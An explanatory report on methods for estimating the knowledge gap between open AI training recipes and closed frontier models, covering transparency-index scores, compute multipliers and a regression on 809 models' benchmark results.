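# How large is the knowledge gap between open AI training recipes and closed frontier models? Methods of estimating it

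## What the knowledge gap is and why it cannot be observed directly

Large language models produce text, code and other output by predicting sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models and sell access to them over the internet. They keep the models' parameters, the billions of learned numbers that determine what a model does, on their own servers, and publish little about how they train the models. Other developers let anyone download their models' parameters, and a smaller group also releases the training data and code. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones.

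Some of the distance between open models and closed frontier models comes from differences in money and hardware. The knowledge gap is the part that comes from know-how, meaning whatever a developer with the same resources but only public knowledge could not reproduce. Researchers estimate it indirectly by scoring what companies disclose, comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing, timing how long open developers take to catch up, and trying to rebuild published results.

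### How developers train a frontier model, and what they publish

Training runs in stages, each starting from the parameters that the previous stage produced. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the fullest public accounts of this process. It covers six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. Other models wrote roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pre-training data. Pre-training uses most of the computing power, so the team settled the main choices beforehand in small experiments. It picked the mix of data by predicting the benchmark scores each mix would give at full size.

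Many developers now add a middle stage, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, usually with more specialised data. In this stage, the K2 Team trained its model on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens and extended the length of text it could handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

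Post-training then turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and completes tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checking program scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged them into one model by combining their parameters, and fine-tuned the result on the remaining weaknesses. All of this took 13.3 days of running time.

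Developers vary enormously in how much they disclose about these stages. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, 380 saved states of its models, the logs of 58 training runs, and the programs that generate the data for the later stages. The disclosures in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) are closer to the norm for downloadable models. The paper, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and is unrelated to K2-Horizon, gives the token count (15.5 trillion), introduces a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training), and outlines how the team synthesised practice tasks for reinforcement learning. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the pre-training documentation of 27 open-weight releases and found that 23 gave the size of the training corpus, but none gave access to the training code or enough information to replicate the data.

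Closed developers publish even less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages, nearly all of them about testing. A few paragraphs cover training, describing a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data that was cleaned and filtered, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". European law now requires developers to fill in a form about their training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticks the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" and names broad types of source. The form gives no proportions, parameter count or account of the reinforcement learning.

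### Weights without a recipe

Three kinds of release follow from this. A closed model is available only as a service. An open-weight model comes with its parameters (its "weights"), whether or not the developer describes the training. A fully open model comes with weights, training data, code and training details. K2-Horizon is one, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe two others. Fully open models are rare among the releases that get attention. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a review of sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

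Anyone who downloads a model gains its capability at once and can run it, adapt it and build products on it. The files also provide some knowledge, because they reveal the architecture. The K2 Team, for example, took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 series. But nobody knows how to recover the full corpus, the filters, the order of the data or the failed experiments from the finished parameters, and a second team would need these to train the next model. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls such releases "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

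A training recipe can also be public when the weights are not. The code release for *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes recipes and evaluation results for 48 training runs whose weights its developers could not release. Anyone who wants those models has to train them again from the recipes.

### A counterfactual definition

The knowledge gap is the difference between a closed model and the best model a competent team could train using only published papers, datasets and code. This definition assumes that the team has the same budget and number of engineers as the closed developer, and the same chips for the same number of months.

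The knowledge gap has a definite size only over a fixed period, such as one model generation, and from a fixed starting date. The period matters because teams gain knowledge partly by using computing power to run experiments, so a team with a frontier budget and ten years would rediscover most of what it lacked. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, AI companies use most of their computing budget for experiments rather than final training runs. The starting date matters because secrets leak and rivals publish.

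A little notation shows where the difficulty lies. Write S(C, K) for the score a developer reaches with computing power C and knowledge K. Let C₁ and K₁ belong to the closed developer, C₀ to an open rival, and let K₀ stand for public knowledge. Then:

- the capability gap is S(C₁, K₁) − S(C₀, K₀);
- the knowledge gap is S(C₁, K₁) − S(C₁, K₀).

Anyone can measure both terms of the capability gap by testing the two models. But the term S(C₁, K₀), which combines frontier resources with public knowledge, describes a model that no one has trained. The companies that can afford such a run have secrets and would use them. The developers who rely most on public knowledge have far less computing power, often about a tenth as much, Epoch AI estimates.

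Measuring the effect of knowledge at the smaller scale instead, as S(C₀, K₁) − S(C₀, K₀), would give the same answer only if methods helped equally at every scale. Epoch AI points out that some do not. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, saves proportionally more computing power the larger the training run. Secrets of this type would look minor in a small experiment even though they matter a great deal at larger scales.

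Even the observable terms are less exact than the notation suggests. Researchers change employers and talk to one another, so an open developer's staff may know things that nobody has published. Some open developers also train on the outputs of closed models, which raises their scores without adding to public knowledge of how to achieve them. The closed developer's C₁ is usually a guess. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but the total can't be calculated without the duration, since six months on the same machines provides six times as much compute as one month.

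### Other gaps that are easy to confuse with it

A capability gap is a difference in what two systems can do, and it can exist even when their training is identical. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have the same weights. Mythos 5 far outscores an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at developing software exploits. Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Anthropic added filters that send those requests to Opus 4.8.

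A compute gap is a difference in the amount of arithmetic used to train models. The K2 Team trained two mid-sized models on the same 22 trillion tokens. One uses about seven times as many parameters for each token, and so about seven times the arithmetic, yet the two score within a few points of each other. The same team built and published both, so there is a compute gap between them but no knowledge gap.

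Data access can differ between developers who understand training equally well. OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' privacy settings. This practice is public, and the idea is simple to copy. But a new company with the same machines and expertise would still start with no users, and therefore no conversations to train on.

A disclosure gap is a shortage of published facts, some of which would not help anyone train a model. In Ul Islam and Zaman's audit, OLMo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lost a point that its predecessor had earned for naming its compute provider. This omission doesn't make the model harder to rebuild, because its data and code are still available. Releasing weights also doesn't guarantee that a company discloses much else. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes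 DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, as "quite opaque".

Extra spending can mask the knowledge gap. Epoch AI judges that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A developer in that position may match a rival's scores while knowing less, and comparing scores alone would show no gap.

### Does a licensed dataset count as knowledge?

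Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists commercially licensed text and images, private datasets from third parties, chats from users who allowed their use, and material from physical texts the company acquired. Much of this can be bought. The team in the thought experiment has the same budget and could sign the same licences, at least where the seller has not promised exclusivity, so it seems right to treat the content itself as a matter of access.

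A lab needs money to license data, but it also needs to know which licences are worth buying, how to clean the material and how much of it to put in the training mix. The same is true of commissioned data. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. A competitor with the same budget could pay for the same hours of work but set the wrong tasks or mark them badly.

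Synthetic data is harder to classify. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6, and Anthropic used models that it has never released commercially. Such data is an asset, but it belongs mostly on the knowledge side, because an outside team could match it only by building equally good generators, for which it would need the methods. However, a method that compares test scores cannot separate the effect of a secret technique from that of an exclusive archive, so its estimates will include both.

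### Compute, multipliers and the units of measurement

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23.6 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same calculation gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI has published neither the parameter count nor an exact number of tokens.

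A compute multiplier is the factor by which a technique, a dataset or a developer's whole training recipe reduces the compute needed to reach a given score. Effective compute is training compute times that factor.

On a hypothetical benchmark, the best public recipe scores 50 at 10²⁴ FLOP, 60 at 10²⁵ and 70 at 10²⁶. A closed developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 66. The public recipe would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that score, so the closed developer has a multiplier of 4 and an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An open rival uses the public recipe with 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 50. Compute accounts for 10 of the 16 points between them, and knowledge accounts for the other 6. If the best closed models improve by two points a month, the rival is eight months behind, and three of those months are due to knowledge.

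The same advantage in this example can therefore appear as a factor of 4, as 6 points, as 3 months or as 38 per cent of the difference. Published estimates use similar units, and each depends on something besides knowledge.

| Unit | What it measures | What can change it while knowledge stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiples | How much more compute the public recipe needs for an equal score | The choice of benchmark and the scale of the comparison |
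| Benchmark points | The difference in score at equal compute | How hard the test is; near its ceiling, all differences shrink |
| Months | The time until open developers reach the same score | The pace of the whole field |
| Shares of variance | How much of the spread in scores across many models goes with the developer or method, and not with compute | Which models are in the sample |
| Checklist points | How many set questions a developer answers publicly | Which questions are on the list |

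The conversions are sensitive to small changes in the example. If the benchmark rose by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, the same 6-point advantage would be worth a factor of 16. If the frontier moved twice as fast, a three-month gap would become six weeks. If the open rival also had 10²⁵ FLOP, knowledge would account for the whole difference, even though no one's knowledge had changed. Checklist points do not convert at all, because a developer can answer many questions without revealing the one technique that mattered.

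Real figures have the same problem. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the new model's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, and credits the architecture together with better training and data recipes. That figure is a compute multiplier, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported it as "2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute", a far bigger claim. On the invented benchmark above, a multiplier of 2.5 adds four points.

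Mozilla converts a lag of 4.4 months into a ratio of 1.74 between the lengths of task that closed and open models can complete. That ratio follows if task lengths double every 5.5 months, Mozilla's figure for closed models. Neither choice of doubling time is wrong, but using Mozilla's figure for open models, 3.9 months, raises the ratio by about a quarter, to about 2.2.

### Why the size matters

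Competition authorities need to know what keeps newcomers out. If compute explains most of the difference between closed and open models, a well-funded entrant can buy enough of it to compete, and authorities should focus on access to chips and data centres. A large knowledge gap would be a reason to examine hiring, employment contracts and trade secret law instead.

Export controls on chips rest on a similar judgement. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute, including many Chinese companies, probably cannot fully make up for the gap through efficiency. But a leaked technique with a multiplier of 4 would help a training run as much as four times the chips, and customs checks would not detect it, so protecting trade secrets is part of the same policy. Anthropic already acts on this view. Fable 5 has filters that detect attempts to train other models on its outputs,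 and others that detect requests for help with building pre-training pipelines or distributed training systems. The company says it worries that it might speed up developers who lack comparable safeguards.

To study how training produces a behaviour, outside safety researchers need models whose data and intermediate states they can inspect. Closed developers do not provide these, so the researchers work on open models and hope that the results carry over to closed ones. That hope is reasonable if closed pipelines mostly use public methods with more compute. But if they depend on techniques no outsider has seen, a finding about OLMo or K2-Horizon may not hold for the models most people use.

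## Transparency scores and what they count

One way to estimate the knowledge gap is to count what each developer discloses and treat the rest as a sign of what outsiders don't know. The best-known such count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has run with other universities since 2023. A foundation model is a large, general model that other products build on. The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it answers adequately in public. The third and latest edition came out in December 2025.

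### How a company gets its score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its indicators into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and code. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself, including its size, test results, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, including usage policies and the number of users. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point, and a sample answer.

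The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to report on its flagship model. Seven agreed, and had four to six weeks to address all 100 indicators. The team wrote reports for six other companies that did not take part but seemed too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It searched their websites, papers, model documentation and regulatory filings by hand. It also used an AI agent built on Claude 4 to search the same kinds of sources, and people checked what the agent found. The agent found much that the human searchers had missed about policies and products, but almost nothing on the upstream indicators. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts are deep inside a few long documents.

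Two team members then separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and had a week to respond, and many followed up with emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified or changed their answers on 19 indicators and gained almost ten points. The final score is the unweighted sum of the points.

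### The 34 upstream indicators

Most of what a rival team would want to know falls in the upstream domain, but so does much that it could not use.

Twelve indicators cover data acquisition. Seven would help someone trying to build a similar model: how the developer acquires data, its largest public datasets, its largest licensed sources, its sources of newly commissioned human work, the instructions it gives those workers, the sources of its synthetic data, and the purposes of that synthetic data. An eighth, on data from the developer's own products, is of little use to a newcomer that has no users. The other four matter to the people involved but would not help anyone train a model: the name of the web crawler and how to block it, notices to users, payments to licensors, and the pay and protection of data workers.

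The three indicators on data processing cover what the developer does to the raw data, why, and how. The last is the most useful to a rival. Knowing which classifier a company uses to filter out low-quality pages, and what it trained the classifier on, helps much more than knowing only that it filters them.

Four of the five indicators on data properties are also useful: the dataset's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, and whether it is described in enough detail for an outsider to rebuild it. The fifth is whether any third party has direct access to the data, but such access mainly helps that third party.

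Four of the nine compute indicators would help a rival plan a training run. They cover the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the final run, its duration, the number and type of chips, and how the developer divides its computing power among teams or stages. Total compute including experiments is more useful for budgeting, and the cloud provider's name and the energy, carbon and water figures would not help. In the index's sample answers, the energy figure is the FLOP count multiplied by a conversion factor, and the carbon and water figures are multiples of the energy figure. A company that works out its FLOP count can therefore earn four points with it.

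Three of the remaining five indicators cover things that belong in any training recipe: the stages of training, the objective of each stage and the training code. The other two cover the organisation chart and the total cost.

That makes 21 upstream indicators that are relevant to reproduction and 13 that are not. Three indicators from the model domain also belong in the count: basic properties such as size and architecture, a detailed description of the architecture, and the earlier models from which the new one derives. This gives a reasonable total of 24 of the 100 indicators, though some borderline cases could be classified either way.

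Even a score of 24 out of 24 would not cover the whole training recipe. No indicator specifically covers learning rates, reward design in reinforcement learning, or failed experiments. Training code would reveal some of this, but the code indicator accepts code that differs from what the developer ran.

### The 2025 results

The average score was 40.69. IBM's 95 is the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The table shows the totals and the three largest groups of upstream indicators.

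| Company | Flagship weights | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
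| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Companies did worst and differed most in the upstream domain, where they averaged 9.2 points out of 34. IBM earned all 34 points, DeepSeek 11, Meta 7, Anthropic 3, OpenAI and xAI 1 each, and Midjourney and Mistral none. Nine companies named their compute provider, the only upstream fact that a clear majority disclosed. Only IBM released training code.

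On average, the five developers with open weights outscored the closed ones in every domain, but IBM and AI21 Labs raise that average. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, average 30. All three scored lower in total than Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which keep their weights closed.

### Why the average fell

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers, and their average score was 58. Much of the 17-point fall in a year comes from changes in the index rather than from developers disclosing less.

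The team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, reworked 36 and left nine unchanged. Many became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for a vague list of what its model can do, whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for after pre-training. A few changes loosened the requirements. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind.

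The list of companies changed too. Five dropped out, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5. The nine companies present in both years fell by only five or six points on average, to 49, so roughly two-thirds of the headline fall comes from the change in the list. Those nine also moved in different directions, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

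Companies also cooperated less. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM reports that 30 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those that left the task to the Stanford team averaged 25. Some of that difference reflects reticence, but much of it arises because a company writing its own report can disclose facts that no search would have found. On 59 per cent of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports scored.

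Wan and colleagues acknowledge that all these changes affect the average, so they compared the companies present in both years on the nine indicators that stayed the same. They found clear cases of companies no longer disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for its newer model it gave the type of chip without the number.

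These cases are good evidence of a retreat from transparency, but they don't show how large it was, because the team did not rescore the 2025 disclosures under the 2024 rules. In one case, Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship changed from Mistral 7B, which was downloadable, to Medium 3, a closed model.

The team expects scores on training data to rise in the next edition because European law now requires public summaries. The increase may be small, because the points for data size, languages and subjects require more exact figures than OpenAI gave in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

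### From low disclosure to a knowledge gap

OpenAI's single upstream point is weak evidence that the company knows a great deal that outsiders do not. The inference requires several assumptions, none of which the index supports very well.

Adding up the points assumes that they are worth about the same, so an organisation chart counts as much as the training code. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for data acquisition and none of the five for data properties, so outsiders know where its data came from but not how much there was or in what proportions. A company can earn some points without revealing anything about the recipe. It can earn the energy point by explaining that its cloud provider has the figure and it does not, and the point on payments for licensed data by saying that its contracts forbid disclosure.

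Another assumption is that outsiders don't know what a company leaves out. Only IBM earned the point for naming licensed data sources, yet newspapers have reported many licensing deals by other companies. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for models whose developers give no figure. A company gets the same zero for not disclosing a textbook method as for not disclosing one that outsiders don't know.

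Public knowledge of a topic depends on the best available account of it, so the average company's disclosure is also the wrong thing to measure. Once one developer publishes a method in full, every other developer can use it, even if the other twelve companies on the list publish nothing. The index covers only companies, so it leaves out organisations that have published some of the best accounts, including the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that makes OLMo, and the K2 Team, which works at a university.

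The last assumption is that the missing facts affect performance. Companies have other reasons to withhold information, especially about data. Several are defending copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one with authors. Publishing a list of datasets could create legal risk even if the list contained nothing a rival would want. Companies can also have commercial reasons to disclose. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more about training data because they take on some of a model's risks.

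The companies' explanations offer some evidence that the information they withhold is valuable. Google said it withheld its training compute because rivals could combine the figure with other facts to work out its approach. Anthropic cited "competitive advantages and intellectual property", but it used the same sentence for 27 indicators, so we can't tell which of them it considers important.

A high score is also a poor guide to how frontier models are trained. IBM says its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, only $2 million of it for the final pre-training run. Knowing everything about a model of that size would answer few questions about how OpenAI trained o3, the model the index used to score OpenAI.

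### Rescoring DeepSeek and OpenAI

DeepSeek is the strongest counterexample to treating the total score as a measure of knowledge. It scored 32 points on the index for R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. That was three points fewer than OpenAI, but DeepSeek published the procedure that turned its base model into R1, and other groups soon tried to copy it.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* describes DeepSeek's training steps. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones, added examples of writing and factual questions, and retrained the base model on the combined set of about 800,000 examples. A second round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests. DeepSeek identified its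 reinforcement learning algorithm as GRPO and released the weights with a configuration file from which anyone can rebuild the architecture.

DeepSeek's total is low mainly because it disclosed little about risks, users and what happens after release, scoring nothing for usage data, impact or post-release monitoring. OpenAI, by contrast, earned 34 of its 35 points outside the upstream domain. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, it earned its one upstream point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how to block it.

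Counting only the 24 indicators that bear on reproduction reverses the order of the two companies.

| Recipe-relevant indicators | Available | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Data processing | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Data properties | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Compute | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Stages, objectives and code | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Architecture and source models | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 13 | 0 |

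DeepSeek's score of 13 could be slightly higher or lower. It got no point for training compute because it never stated a FLOP figure, although Stanford CRFM notes that outsiders can estimate one from the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek published. Counting that would raise the score to 14. Its two points for data processing rest on a general statement that it filters out personal information, hate speech, pornography, spam and similar content. OpenAI's remarks about "rigorous filtering", safety classifiers and the removal of personal data are only somewhat vaguer but earned no points. Without those two points, DeepSeek would have 11, and no reasonable adjustment would put OpenAI ahead.

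The items DeepSeek left out are more informative than its total score because they show where it may have knowledge that the public lacks. Nine of its 11 missing points concern data. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data, but didn't list the sources, break the data down by language or subject, or explain how its filters work. The other two missing points are the FLOP figure and the training code. A team starting from DeepSeek's papers would therefore have the architecture and the order of the training stages, but would have to assemble its own data and write its own code.

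OpenAI may have trained o3 with techniques nobody else has, or it may have used much the same procedure as DeepSeek with more computing power and better data. Its transparency score of zero fits both explanations equally well. Disclosure limits how large a knowledge gap can be, because a fully published method is no longer secret, but a lack of disclosure doesn't show that there is a gap at all.

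### Checklists built around reproduction

Other checklists are based on whether an outsider could rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer must meet all of these conditions, so disclosing something else, such as a carbon estimate, does not make up for missing training code.

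The Transparency Index uses part of this definition for its indicator on whether outsiders can replicate the data. To earn the point, a developer must list all its training data that is public or available from third parties, and say where to get it. Of the 13 companies, only IBM has this point and those for both training code and open weights.

A strict standard of this kind fixes the problem of weighting every item equally, but it hides partial disclosure. DeepSeek and OpenAI both fail it, even though DeepSeek published more than half of the recipe-relevant items and OpenAI published none. The strict test is needed to judge whether someone can rebuild a particular model, but a graded list shows more about how much the public knows about training models in general, because a team can combine DeepSeek's account of reinforcement learning with another developer's data.

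Neither type of checklist measures how good the model is. A developer can meet every item with a weak model, and its complete recipe would still leave a large knowledge gap between the public and frontier developers. To estimate the size of that gap, researchers have to compare models' capabilities with the computing power used to build them.

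## Capability residuals at equal training compute

When two developers use the same training compute and one produces a better model, the difference must come from something else, such as better data, architecture or post-training. A model's capability residual is the part of its score that training compute does not explain. It reflects the knowledge gap more closely than a transparency score does, because it compares what models can do at equal compute.

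Researchers measure capability residuals by collecting many models with known scores and known training compute, fitting a curve of score against the logarithm of compute, and calculating how far each model lies above or below the curve. They can report that distance in points or convert it into a compute multiplier.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's benchmark scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into those capabilities. The approach relies on this idea. If the idea is correct, a single number can summarise how well a developer trains models.

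### A regression on 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) applied this method to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took most of the scores from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested open-weight models under the same conditions, and added scores for closed models from other sources. Their main benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns zero.

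No score can exceed 100 per cent, so a straight line would eventually predict impossible results. The team therefore converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which have no upper limit. A score of 50 per cent becomes 0, 73 per cent becomes 1 and 88 per cent becomes 2. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

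The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field, with one value for each of three periods. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, has one value for each of ten major developers, relative to a group of small ones. The model effect is whatever remains, including specialisation, fine-tuning choices and luck.

The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. Multiplying compute by some factor M adds β × log₁₀(M), so setting this equal to any other effect and solving for M turns that effect into a compute multiplier:

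M = 10^(effect / β)

The period effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score. That is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the three- to fourfold rates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects from three other sources. The agreement may be partly luck, because the effect for the middle period is 0.702, which implies that the field made no shared progress between the middle period and the last.

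The same formula gives a multiplier for each developer, relative to the small ones.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
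| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

Models from the same developer vary just as widely in how efficiently they turn compute into scores. After controlling for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a developer's average is a poor predictor of any one model's efficiency.

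### How much compute explains

The team also asked how much of the spread in scores is associated with each factor. This is hard to answer because the best-known developers also tend to use the most compute, so the factors overlap. Suppose that compute alone explains 40 per cent of the spread, developer alone explains 30, and the two together explain 50. If a researcher adds compute to the equation first, compute is credited with 40 and developer with 10, but if developer is added first, it is credited with 30 and compute with 20. A Shapley decomposition averages over every possible order, which here gives compute 30 and developer 20.

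Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores and model effects explain 47 per cent. Developer effects and shared progress account for the other 21 per cent, most of it from developer effects. In smaller samples of major developers' models, the developer share reaches 34 per cent. These shares depend on an arbitrary rule for dividing the overlap between factors. If a company has both more compute and better methods than its rivals, averaging over the orders in which factors are added gives each some of the credit but can't show which one raised the scores.

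The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation on individual models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 per cent of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These shares depend on the baseline from which compute is counted, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. GPT-4.5 is 2.5 higher in log-odds. Compute contributes +2.9, which is more than the whole gain, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3, and the model effect −1.3. The contributions do not sum exactly to 2.5 because of rounding.

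Compute dominates this comparison because, by the team's figures, the best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold in two years, far more than any multiplier in the table. But the training compute of closed and open developers at any one time is often within a factor of ten or so, and a multiplier of 5 or 10 is large next to that. The finding that compute drove the frontier forward is therefore compatible with a substantial knowledge gap between rivals.

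### OpenAI against DeepSeek

In the regression table, the effect is 0.805 for OpenAI, a closed developer, and 0.282 for DeepSeek, an open one. Dividing the difference of 0.523 by 0.789 gives 0.663, and 10^0.663 is about 4.6. At face value, DeepSeek needs about 4.6 times as much compute as OpenAI to get the same MMLU-Pro score.

However, OpenAI's standard error is 0.692, which is larger than the difference. A 95 per cent interval for OpenAI's effect runs from about −0.55 to 2.16, so OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less compute-efficient than a small developer to about 550 times more. The data do not establish that OpenAI differs from small developers or from DeepSeek.

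The standard errors are largest for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all keep their best models closed. This is probably because their models use far more compute than those of the small developers in the comparison group. The regression predicts what a small developer would score at that scale, and the larger the gap in compute, the more an error in the slope β affects the prediction. A slightly steeper slope would make all three companies look less efficient.

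The ratio also depends on which models are in the sample. The published coefficients imply that OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek is only a factor of 1.9 among the 122 models from major developers, but 4.2 among the 61 largest of those models. All three estimates modestly favour the closed developer, but none is precise enough to rule out equality.

### Guesses about closed models' compute

These calculations treat each model's training compute as known. For open-weight models it usually is, because developers publish the parameter and token counts. Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI for 16 models, including the large proprietary ones, and acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain.

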